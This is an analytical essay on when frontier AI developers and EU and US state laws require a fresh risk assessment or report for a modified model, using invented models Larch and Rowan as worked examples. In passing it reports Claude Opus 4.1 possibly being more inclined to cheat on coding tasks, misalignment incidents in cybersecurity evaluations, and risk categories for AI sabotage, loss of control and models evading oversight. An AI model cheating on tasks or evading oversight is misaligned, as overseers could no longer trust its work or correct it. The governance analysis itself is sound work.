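In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The top two of the new framework's three risk tiers for biology and cybersecurity closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. The new framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it starts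 at a lower level of harm. A single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is enough, whereas the Preparedness Framework addresses thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Much of what the new document adds on later changes concerns the Model Report, which records the risk assessment and safeguards for a model. OpenAI makes three commitments of different strength:

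| Step | When | OpenAI's word |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a risk assessment and update the Model Report as appropriate | There are reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined" | Will |
| Decide whether the Model Report needs an update | Every six months, for the most capable models | Will |
| Run "lighter-touch" evaluations | "Appropriate trigger points", which may include the release of an updated model | May |

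The first commitment applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI gives three examples of what could undermine the earlier judgment: further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. The list is good because it covers changes to the system as well as to the weights, but OpenAI sets no deadline for the update.

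The rule's weakness is the order of its steps. OpenAI must act once it has reasonable grounds to think that the old judgment has failed, but it may choose not to run the light-touch tests most likely to provide those grounds. If it skipped the tests and so lacked the grounds, the stronger duty would not apply. The Preparedness Framework has the same circularity, but the newer document identifies the missing test and what could prompt it. Changing "may" to "will" for every updated model would fix most of the problem.

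The six-monthly decision provides a backstop, but OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. The exemption for unchanged capabilities has two weaknesses. OpenAI can't be confident that capabilities are unchanged unless it has measured them, and a model's safeguards can weaken while its capabilities stay the same. OpenAI should still have to reassess the model if it learns that the safeguards have weakened.

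OpenAI says that it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". This record could prove more useful than any of the triggers above. For Larch, OpenAI might note that the March assessment was based on the model having no internet access and no customer fine-tuning. Anyone planning a browser launch would then know in advance that the old assessment did not cover it. OpenAI does not specifically promise in the document to publish these conditions.

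### What has changed since August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. It planned to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, and to better account for what future models could do. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify its practices for documenting safety before large training runs. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a revision of either the Preparedness Framework or the Frontier Governance Framework, so the April 2025 rule for new and updated deployments still seems to be in force.

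In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It also wrote that it should halt further development of a model that reached Critical until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released Astra two days after rating it Critical. It apparently did so under the existing text. Before the release, it had paused some training for two weeks and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls.

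OpenAI described Astra's safeguards and judged them sufficient, so it may believe it met the condition for continuing. But it described those safeguards in announcements about one model, and the published framework still has no general standard for Critical. Someone assessing a later change to Astra has no fixed list of requirements to check it against.

### Two launches under these rules

Suppose the company behind Larch has adopted both of OpenAI's frameworks, and its models are subject to the EU AI Act. In May it wants to launch the agent product. Larch scored 40 in March, below the threshold of 50, so it has no Safeguards Report. The agent is a new deployment, and with a better scaffold and hours to work, it could plausibly gain 10 points. The answer to all three questions is therefore yes, and the company must run the tests. The agent might not advance the frontier, but it makes the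 March report "no longer reasonably applicable", since that report described a chatbot without internet access.

The testers try the best scaffolds they can find, including some stronger than the product's own, and get a score of 49. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group could stop there, because the score is below the threshold. It would do better to ask for a deep dive, since the score is only one point below and the company is supposed to treat any such score as a lower bound. If the agent materially increases risk, the company also has to complete a systemic risk assessment and update the Model Report as appropriate.

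The second launch involves Rowan, an invented model that is stronger than Larch. Rowan is already High in biology and has a Safeguards Report for that category, but it is below High in cybersecurity. On 10 August the company retrains Rowan to give it a warmer tone and keeps the same name. The retraining also unexpectedly takes Rowan over the High threshold in cybersecurity.

Nobody sees a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold, so the company runs no capability tests. The update does fit the fourth example, but nobody could know that without measuring the gain. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the company may run a light-touch evaluation when it releases the update. If it runs one that includes cybersecurity, it should discover the problem within days. It then has to assess Rowan fully and put safeguards against cyber misuse in place.

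If the company skips that evaluation, the next scheduled check is its six-monthly decision on whether to update Rowan's Model Report. It last made that decision on 1 August, so the next is due around 1 February. At that point, the company plans to release a more capable successor on 20 February, less than a month away, so it can decide that no update is needed. Rowan will have been on sale above the High threshold for more than five months without the safeguards that High requires, and its Model Report will still describe the model as it was before August.

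## Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's rules for later versions

OpenAI's rule requires someone to guess, before any testing, whether a change could matter. Google tries to replace that guess with a quick check of each retrained version. Anthropic began in 2023 with a testing timetable. It now relies on a regular report covering all its public models, and on its own judgment of which new models need a separate analysis between reports.

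### Google's check on a retrained version

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1 of the policy for models from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. It sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. Since April it has also set lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it tests the model against these levels in a "critical capability assessment". It may skip this assessment for a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if an internal governance body accepts the risk.

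A later version of the same model needs another full assessment only if two conditions hold:

1. The version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.
2. Google believes that the gain could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risk.

The meaning of the second condition depends on the justification. Google accepts a model below every threshold because the model lacks the abilities needed to cause severe harm, so the condition concerns whether the new version might reach a threshold. If a model has already reached one, Google relies on safeguards, the scale of the release and what other companies' models already offer. A much stronger version of that model could need a new assessment even if it had no further threshold to reach. This improves on OpenAI's rule, which, read literally, would not require new tests in that case.

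Google runs what it calls a material capability change assessment to find out whether a version has gained enough capability to matter. In rough outline, staff take one or more checkpoints from a finished post-training run and look at each one's provenance (where it came from), size, input and output types, and scores on general benchmarks. They compare each checkpoint with the last one that went through a critical capability assessment. They may also run light versions of the dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds.

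The choice of baseline is the best part of the rule because it keeps a large total gain from going unnoticed when it builds up over a series of small retrainings.

The rule's weakness is its reliance on general benchmarks. A retraining that added nine points in virology and nothing in coding or mathematics might look immaterial, and Google says only that it "may" run the biology tests that would reveal the gain. The rule also responds only to gains in capability. If the August update left Larch's knowledge unchanged but made it more likely to answer dangerous questions, neither condition would be met. Google would have to detect the problem through its post-release monitoring, which it says may lead it to update its safeguards.

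These rules apply to versions of "the same model". In the glossary, Google counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come "primarily from the same foundational training run", whatever the product is called. Larch after the August retraining is therefore the same model as Larch in March. A successor trained from scratch is a new model and automatically gets a full assessment.

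The word "primarily" will get harder to apply because reinforcement learning can add new skills. A version may eventually get more of its dangerous abilities from later training than from the original run, and Google gives no way to measure how much each contributed. A company that kept building on one base model for two years could argue throughout that it had a single model, and therefore that no version needed an automatic assessment.

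### A tool added without any training

Google's check follows a post-training run. When Larch's company adds a browser in the spring, the weights stay the same, so there is no such run. It is therefore unclear what would prompt another check under Google's rule.

Google's main approach is to test in advance for the systems that people are likely to build with a model. In a critical capability assessment, it seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". If Larch's testers had done this in March, they might have included a browser, since that addition was easy to foresee. They might then have recorded 52 instead of 40 and learned before the launch that Larch with a browser was above the threshold of 50. A company that tests this way has less need of a trigger for new tools, because the first assessment already covers them.

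The approach works for products that someone has planned or could guess, but it does less for a scaffold invented eight months later. Google leaves a margin for surprises by setting "alert thresholds", which warn when a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. But it sets them only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. If the alert for Larch were at 45, a model scoring 44 would not set it off, and the fivefold scaffold from the earlier example, which added about nine points, would raise that model's score to 53.

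The wording is loose enough that a careful employee could use it to justify a check when a product team adds a tool. Google says it manages risk "as appropriate" both before and after release, and the glossary says that change assessments "typically" follow post-training, which allows for assessments at other times. But neither statement requires anyone to act when a tool is added. Requiring the check at such launches too would help only if staff also compared the tools, because a model whose weights are unchanged will usually have the same provenance, size, modality and benchmark scores.

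### How Google dropped its intervals

In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models every time effective compute rose sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Version 2, from February 2025, referred to evaluating the most powerful models regularly but gave no interval. Version 3.1 has no general interval for retesting a released model. It states that Google may run its tests "more frequently" if progress speeds up, but it does not give a usual frequency.

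Google's change log does not explain the decision. It gives only dates for versions 2 and 3, and describes part of the April 2026 revision as adding detail on risk management. Google's two remaining recurring duties are to review the framework at least once a year and to periodically reassess the risk of misalignment from any model capable enough to get around basic oversight. Neither duty requires regular biology or cybersecurity tests of a model already on sale.

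### Anthropic's timetable, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's history is better documented, partly because the company admitted missing a deadline. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. It also called for a sixfold buffer between a model that passed the tests and the dangerous level.

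A model that was at least a factor of six below the danger level when it passed could grow fourfold before the next test and still be at least a factor of 1.5 below that level.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. It had completed its latest evaluations three days late. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers, and the company had not designed the tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2 of the policy, published with the review, extended the three-month interval to six months and replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how much a model might improve.

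Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones and of better methods. It also thought the science was too immature to say how wide the buffer should be. The first reason is serious. If a hurried test of Larch gives 40 and a careful one would have given 47, running the hurried test twice as often does not make up for the difference. But Anthropic loosened the rules on both the interval and the buffer at once. A longer interval between tests calls for a wider buffer, and after October 2024 the policy did not specify the buffer's width.

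### Risk Reports since February 2026

Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the fourfold and six-month tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, in force since July, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest when it updated its policy page on 2 December. It has three duties that bear on changed models:

| Anthropic must publish | When |
|---|---|
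| A Risk Report on all its public models and some internal ones | Every three to six months |
| An analysis of a newly released model | When the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
| An analysis of an internal model | Within 30 days of determining that it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model already analysed |

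Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because of competition. Earlier versions committed it to reducing its own risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic came to think that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. This reasoning explains why Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, but not why it gave up a timetable for tests.

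A likelier reason is that the tests no longer gave clear results. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it liked. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than its model Claude Opus 4.5. Version 3 appears to extend that promise to other risks.

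Anthropic's duties are now to publish rather than to test, but a Risk Report must still include evaluation results for each model it covers. Anthropic can analyse similar models as a group and decide how thorough each evaluation should be.

A new model can go almost seven months without appearing in the regular report, which covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If one report has a coverage date of 1 January and comes out on 31 January, a model released on 2 January need not appear until the next report, which could come out as late as 31 July. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, after the 15 July coverage date of its August report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), remarked that a month-old coverage date would have seemed fine a year earlier but no longer did. Anthropic fills the gap with a system card for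 each model release, but a new tool or scaffold for an existing model might have to wait for the next report, since it may have no system card of its own and is not obviously a new model.

A change in May 2026 also made the separate analyses easier to avoid. Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new model with those in its last Risk Report. Since version 3.3, it has compared a new model with every model whose risks it has analysed in public, including in a system card. Suppose the last report covered Larch when it scored 40, the company counts a gain of eight points as significant, and it then releases versions that score 45 and 50. Under the old wording, the second release needs an analysis because it scores ten points more than the version in the report. Under the new wording, if the system card for the first release discussed its risks, the second release is compared with that version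 too and needs no analysis, because the gain is only five points. That would be reasonable if the system card discussed the risks thoroughly, but even a brief discussion would raise the baseline to 45.

Anthropic's policy is stronger than Google's on safeguards. If Anthropic describes a protection in a Risk Report, it must either keep to that description or track noteworthy departures and report them, generally in the next Risk Report. These reports should therefore disclose a weakened filter even if the model has not changed.

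Anthropic's rules are also stronger on models that stay inside the company. Google does its full assessment before an external release, though it separately assesses some high-risk internal uses. Anthropic must cover an unreleased model in its reports if the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did, and always if the company uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Its August 2026 report therefore discussed an internal "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not intend to release the model. Mowshowitz noted that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how far a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, the strongest model then available outside the company.

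The 30-day deadline for internal models has a weakness because it runs from Anthropic's own determination rather than from the model's first use. A company that was slow to decide would also postpone its deadline.

### How Anthropic has applied the tests

Four releases show what Anthropic did under the old test and the new one.

| Release | Main comparison | Anthropic's judgment | Biology and chemistry testing |
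|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Opus 4 | Not "notably more capable" | Voluntary automated tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Opus 4.6 | "Significantly more capable" | Automated tests, expert testing and a human trial |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Mythos Preview | Does not advance the frontier | Automated tests only |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Mythos 5 | Its most capable model yet | Automated tests, expert testing and human trials |

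Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1 gives the clearest example of the old thresholds in use. Opus 4.1 had less than four times the effective compute of Opus 4, and six months of improvements had not accumulated, so the policy required no new tests. Anthropic ran some anyway and found that Opus 4.1 went along with flagrant misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4 and might be somewhat more inclined to cheat on coding tasks. Neither change was a gain in capability, so a trigger based on capability would not have prompted tests for them.

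Mythos Preview was the first model assessed under version 3. Anthropic judged it significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the February Risk Report. This made an analysis compulsory, and Anthropic published one in the system card, along with a separate document on misalignment. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low, but that the risk from misalignment was higher than for earlier models. It also disclosed that late in the process it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. Since this assessment was unusually thorough, similar oversights could certainly occur in the brief comparison used to decide whether a model needs an assessment.

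Opus 4.8 is a more typical case and a harder test of the rule. Anthropic judged that the model fell between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, so it left out expert testing and trials with human participants. The scores mostly support this judgment. Mythos Preview matched or beat Opus 4.8 on 19 of the 21 biological measures that Anthropic reported, including a virology test on which Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 and Mythos Preview 0.574. Opus 4.8 did better on the other two, which were a measure of predicting how RNA sequences behave and one of five criteria in a test of evading DNA order screening.

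The comparison could understate the risk from Opus 4.8, because anyone could use that model, whereas Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A similar ability could therefore do more harm in Opus 4.8. Anthropic had anticipated part of this problem. It had based its conclusion that Mythos Preview fell short of the higher biological threshold on what the model could do, and had said that the associated risk would stay low even after a general release. For misalignment, it separately considered what risk general access would add.

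Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 made a similar comparison in July and found the model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), accepted the reasoning provided someone had checked whether half the price and a higher speed made a difference. This condition is fair because, at half the price, a misuser can make twice as many attempts for the same money.

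Small differences between models can also depend on how the developer runs the test. On the original version of the virology test, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports both sets of scores and does not treat the differences as meaningful. That is probably right, but it means that "not more capable" can only be a rough judgment when two models are this close.

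Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights but have different safeguards. Anthropic tested dangerous capabilities on Mythos 5.1, the less restricted of the two, and applied the results to both. For some of these tests, it used an earlier version with its refusals removed. This is a sound way to cover two products with one capability assessment. The safeguards still need their own tests, and Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's separately.

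Risk assessments of cheaper models now depend on a chain of such comparisons. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5.5 was weaker than Opus 5.5 on most of its tests, and cited the finding that Opus 5.5 had not reached the higher thresholds. The reliability of these comparisons depends on the most recent full assessment in the chain, so a reader has to trace them back to a model that experts tested.

### Fixed dates or judgment

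The main advantage of a fixed date is that nobody has to guess whether an update needs testing, so a team that is wrongly confident about its update still has to test it. The rule also covers changes that nobody would think of as a release, such as a better scaffold or new outside information. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A rule that applied only when a new model was more capable would not have required the company to reconsider its estimate, whereas a regular report gives it an occasion to do so.

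Fixed dates are also easier to enforce. Anthropic could admit to being three days late only because its policy set a number of days. A company seems unlikely to admit that it was slightly wrong to judge a model "not significantly more capable."

The main arguments for using judgment instead of a fixed interval concern the quality of assessments and the effort they take. Anthropic's complaint about the three-month interval was that a deadline encourages finishing an assessment over doing it well. Models are also now released so often that no single interval suits every test. Anthropic published system cards for at least six releases between April and the start of September 2026, and a six-month rule might not have required a new assessment until after all of them. A monthly rule would have kept up with the releases, but no company could run a careful trial with human participants every month,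 and most of those trials would have been on models weaker than one the company had already tested.

Outside opinion on Anthropic's change has been mixed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. It welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account, and it raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal commentary published on the day of the release, predicts that the retreat from hard commitments will upset people but notes that Anthropic could always revise them. Anthropic did so in October 2024, when it doubled an interval after missing it. This suggests that the interval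 did not bind the company tightly, although Anthropic did have to make the change in public.

The dispute is easier to settle if cheap automated tests have different rules from expensive tests that involve experts and volunteers. Companies could run automated tests of dangerous capabilities on every public version and repeat them every few months on versions still on sale, including with new tools. They could then use their judgment to decide when to bring in experts and volunteers. Anthropic is already fairly close to this. It ran automated tests on Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8 when it saw no need for more, and its Risk Reports must include evaluation results for every public model. Google has described suitable automated tests, but it has not promised to run them on each new version or set a date for repeating them on old ones.

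## Changed models in EU and US law and in other developers' frameworks

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote their own test for when a changed model needs a new risk assessment, and each can rewrite it, though legislators have begun to limit that freedom. In the EU, a code of practice lists kinds of change that can require a new assessment, including new tools. California and New York require a public report on any "substantially modified" model but let the developer decide what counts as substantial. Launching a browser tool for an existing model could therefore require a full reassessment under the EU code but no report under Californian law.

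### The EU's test

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting obligations under the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. Before putting such a model on the market, a company that signs up gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which has to justify the company's view that the model's risks are acceptable. The need for a new assessment after a later change depends on whether that justification still holds.

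The company must update the report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The code gives five examples:

1. One of the conditions that the company said would end the justification has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances (such as its access to tools and computing power) have changed materially or will do so. The code mentions further post-training, additional tools and more computing time per answer.
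3. The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
5. New developments, such as much better test methods, suggest that the old assessment was materially wrong.

This list covers more than gains in capability. If the August changes left Larch's knowledge of biology the same but made it more likely to answer dangerous questions, its propensities would have changed, and an update could be due. A weakened filter is not among the examples, but it would still fall under the general rule if the company had relied on the filter to judge the risk acceptable.

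To update its assessment, the company must repeat the full process, not just edit the document. It has to identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and add protections if they are not. It may reuse any part of the old assessment that is still appropriate. If a model gains a browser, for example, the company might repeat the biology and cybersecurity tests with web access and keep the parts of the assessment that browsing does not affect.

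If the company deliberately changes a model and releases the change, it must finish the assessment and the updated report before the release. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. All six changes to Larch were deliberate, so the stricter deadline would apply to each one that undermined the justification. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework omits this deadline.

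The phrase "reasonable grounds" has the same problem as OpenAI's rule, since a company that runs no tests may never find any grounds. The code partly solves this because signatories commit to running "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life, whereas OpenAI says only that it "may" run them. The company chooses the trigger points and has to justify its choice in its framework. They can depend on time, training compute, user access, computing time per answer or affordances. If Larch's company chose to test every quarter and after every retraining, a browser launched in April might go untested until the end of June.

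The code also sets a fixed interval of six months between updates for a company's most capable models, with almost the same exemptions as OpenAI's framework. The code exempts an unchanged model only if its capabilities, propensities and affordances are all the same as in the last report, while OpenAI's framework requires only that its capabilities have not materially changed. Suppose Larch is given a browser and scores 40 with or without it. Its affordances have changed, so the company loses the exemption on the natural reading of the code but keeps it on OpenAI's wording.

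### How versions and integrations count

The code uses the word "model" more broadly than most frameworks do. One model can have many versions, for example with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. In a risk assessment, "the model" means all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. Larch with a browser is therefore a version of Larch, and the company cannot exclude it from the assessment by giving it a separate product name.

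The safety chapter covers models, not systems, but the assessment should include the software around a model as far as the company can reasonably foresee it. Under the rules on elicitation, testers in a full assessment must at least match the tools and scaffolds that the company plans or is considering for the model. They must also match those already in use with similar models, if the company knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own.

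This second requirement is broader than it may seem. Web browsing was common in chatbots long before Larch's invented launch in March, so its company could hardly rule browsing out and should have tested Larch with a browser from the start. If it did, the April launch of browsing probably doesn't undermine the March justification, which already covered it. The same goes for an ordinary agent scaffold, but a kind of scaffold that nobody had built in March would make the update rule relevant again.

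A new integration can also require an update, even when the company itself has changed nothing. Suppose the March report assumed that people would use Larch by typing questions into a chat window. In June a customer connects Larch to laboratory robots. The weights are the same, but the use is materially different, so the company must update its report within a reasonable time of finding out. The report must explain what the company assumed about integrations and how uncertain it was, so a regulator can compare the new use with those assumptions.

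The weak point is that a company may not find out how other firms are using its model. A company that builds a product on its own model must monitor the model inside that product. For other firms' products, the code suggests methods such as user feedback and privacy-preserving analysis of usage data, and the company has to record integrations only as far as it is aware of them. A company that sells access to Larch through its own servers may notice thousands of requests about pipetting, but it will see much less if it has released the weights.

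Under the code, a company should also leave a margin for error when it decides that a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements to the model after the assessment, tests that missed some of the model's capabilities, and people getting around the safeguards. These are the right things to allow for, but the code does not specify how wide the margin should be. A company that claimed a margin of 10 points for Larch would have to explain the figure in its Model Report.

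### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A company that makes a weaker or nearly identical model can ask for lighter treatment by comparing it with a "safe reference model". The reference must either have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, in which case the AI Office must also have its report. The company must have enough information about the reference, which the code assumes if the company built it, and no other reason to think the reference's risks are unacceptable.

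The new model then has to pass three tests, separately for each risk:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant light-weight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the two models, for example in their tools or safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other grounds for thinking that it has increased.

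Suppose the company compares Larch Mini with Larch on two biology benchmarks that each have an error of about 2 points. Larch scores 40 and 62, and Larch Mini scores 35 and 63. The one-point gain is within the error, so Larch Mini passes the second test. If Larch Mini had scored 70 instead of 63, its average would be only 1.5 points above Larch's, but the company could not rely on the average and would have to show that the 8-point gain made no material difference to the risk.

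This is stricter than a judgment about which model is more capable overall. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4.8 as weaker than Claude Mythos Preview even though Opus 4.8 did better on two of 21 biological measures. Under the code, a company in that position would have to explain the two exceptions. It would also have to consider who could use each model, because the code lists release strategy and number of users as sources of risk. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

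Passing mainly reduces outside scrutiny, because the company does not need independent external testing for the risk in question. If the model passes for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. It must still complete the full assessment before launch and update its report if the justification fails.

Letting older models serve as references without a full assessment seems a small loophole. Models from before July 2025 are now so far behind that few new frontier models could score no higher than one of them on every test. A chain of comparisons is more worrying, because small gains could add up. Larch could be the reference for a second version that scores slightly higher, and the second version for a third, with each gain small enough to disregard. Each version must complete its own full assessment before it can become a reference, which should limit this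 problem if the company does those assessments properly. If a reference later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or fully assess the newer model.

### "Substantially modified" in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The act does not define "substantially modified".

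The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, a large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million counting its affiliates, must publish how it decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", as part of its framework for managing catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they need not disclose how they decide which models qualify.

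The developer must also comply with its framework, so a published test has some force until the developer changes it. After a material change to the framework, the developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Larch's company could therefore loosen its test on 1 June, release an update on 2 June without a report, and publish the looser test on 1 July.

The law requires the same report for a new model and a new version, so it makes little difference which name a developer gives a release. A modification is exempt only if it falls short of "substantial", a term with no numerical threshold in the statute. Anthropic, which supported the law, values this kind of flexibility because accepted practice is still developing. That is a fair reason to leave out a number, but it means two companies can make the same change and only one of them has to report it.

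SB 53 does use a number to define a frontier model, which is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose Larch's original training took 9 × 10²⁵ calculations and the August retraining took another 2 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so Larch becomes a frontier model in August and needs its first report, even if the retraining only made its tone warmer. A much more dangerous model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ calculations would not need a report. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but its review does not cover the term "substantially modified".

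SB 53 requires little in the report itself. Every frontier developer gives basic facts such as the release date, the kinds of output and the intended uses. Large developers also summarise the risk assessments they carried out under their own frameworks, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law does not require a new assessment for a modified model. If a company tested a model in March and its framework treats those tests as still valid for a modified version released in August, the August report can summarise the March tests. Readers therefore need to check the test dates before taking the report as evidence of new work.

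### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will take effect on 1 January 2027. An amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the Act's original provisions and replaced them with quite different ones. The governor signed the bill on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

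New York's amended law copies California's rule on changed models almost word for word, including the undefined phrase "substantially modified" and the duty on large developers to publish how they apply it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that the original law did not require such a report.

The amendment to New York's act also removed a provision on distilled models. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes how the original definition of a frontier model included models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost was over $5 million. If Larch had qualified as a frontier model, a Larch Mini that cost $8 million to distil and had similar capabilities would have qualified too. The amended text does not mention distillation, so Larch Mini now qualifies in its own right only if its training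 passes 10²⁶ calculations, which is unlikely for a small model. Someone could argue that Larch Mini is a "substantially modified version" of Larch, but its weights are entirely new, and neither state's law makes clear whether such a model counts as a modified version.

New York's act differs from California's in two small ways that could matter later. It requires large developers to describe their approach "in detail", which makes it harder to comply with just a sentence promising to decide case by case. The state office that administers the act can also make rules to implement it, so the office could eventually explain what "substantially modified" means without another law.

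| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A model with all its relevant versions | A general-purpose model trained with over 10²⁶ calculations | Same as SB 53 |
| Trigger | The justification for accepting the risk no longer holds | The model is new or "substantially modified" | Same as SB 53 |
| What is due | A full assessment and an updated report to the AI Office | A public report | A public report |
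| Fixed interval for released models | Six months for the most capable, with exemptions | None | None |
| Added tools | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Fine-tuning | Named, as further post-training | Named only for counting compute | Named only for counting compute |
| Distilled versions | Not named, but can qualify as "similarly safe or safer" | Not named | Not named, though the original text covered them |

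### State-law documents and five more frameworks

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations, and describes its separate Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy, which may go further than the law. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and has tiers for rating a model's capabilities. Anthropic's test for a substantial modification belongs in the compliance framework, although the company's announcement of the framework does not mention one.

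Because of this separation, Anthropic may have to apply two tests to a changed Claude model. Under its voluntary policy, it asks whether a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and under SB 53 it asks whether it has substantially modified an existing one. A version with the same abilities but weaker safeguards would not count as significantly more capable, but it might well count as substantially modified. Google is in a similar position. Its Frontier Safety Framework has a test for when a later version needs a new assessment, while SB 53 requires large developers to explain when a later version needs a new public report.

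A company could answer both kinds of question in one document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53 and existing policies. The simplest way to define "substantially modified" would be to use the EU's list, so that a material change in capabilities, behavior, tools or integrations would also require a report in California.

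The frameworks of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA vary more than those of the three companies already discussed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared them in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect.

| Framework | What the company rates | How it judges danger | Rule on when to test | Commitment to full elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "Frontier AI", allowing for the planned release | Whether the AI would "uniquely enable" an attack | Yes | Yes |
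| Microsoft | A model | Four levels, from low to critical | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | An Amazon frontier model | Critical capability thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Its AI models | Largely by scores on benchmarks | None | None |
| NVIDIA | A model, its intended use and its autonomy | A risk category that depends on all three | None | None |

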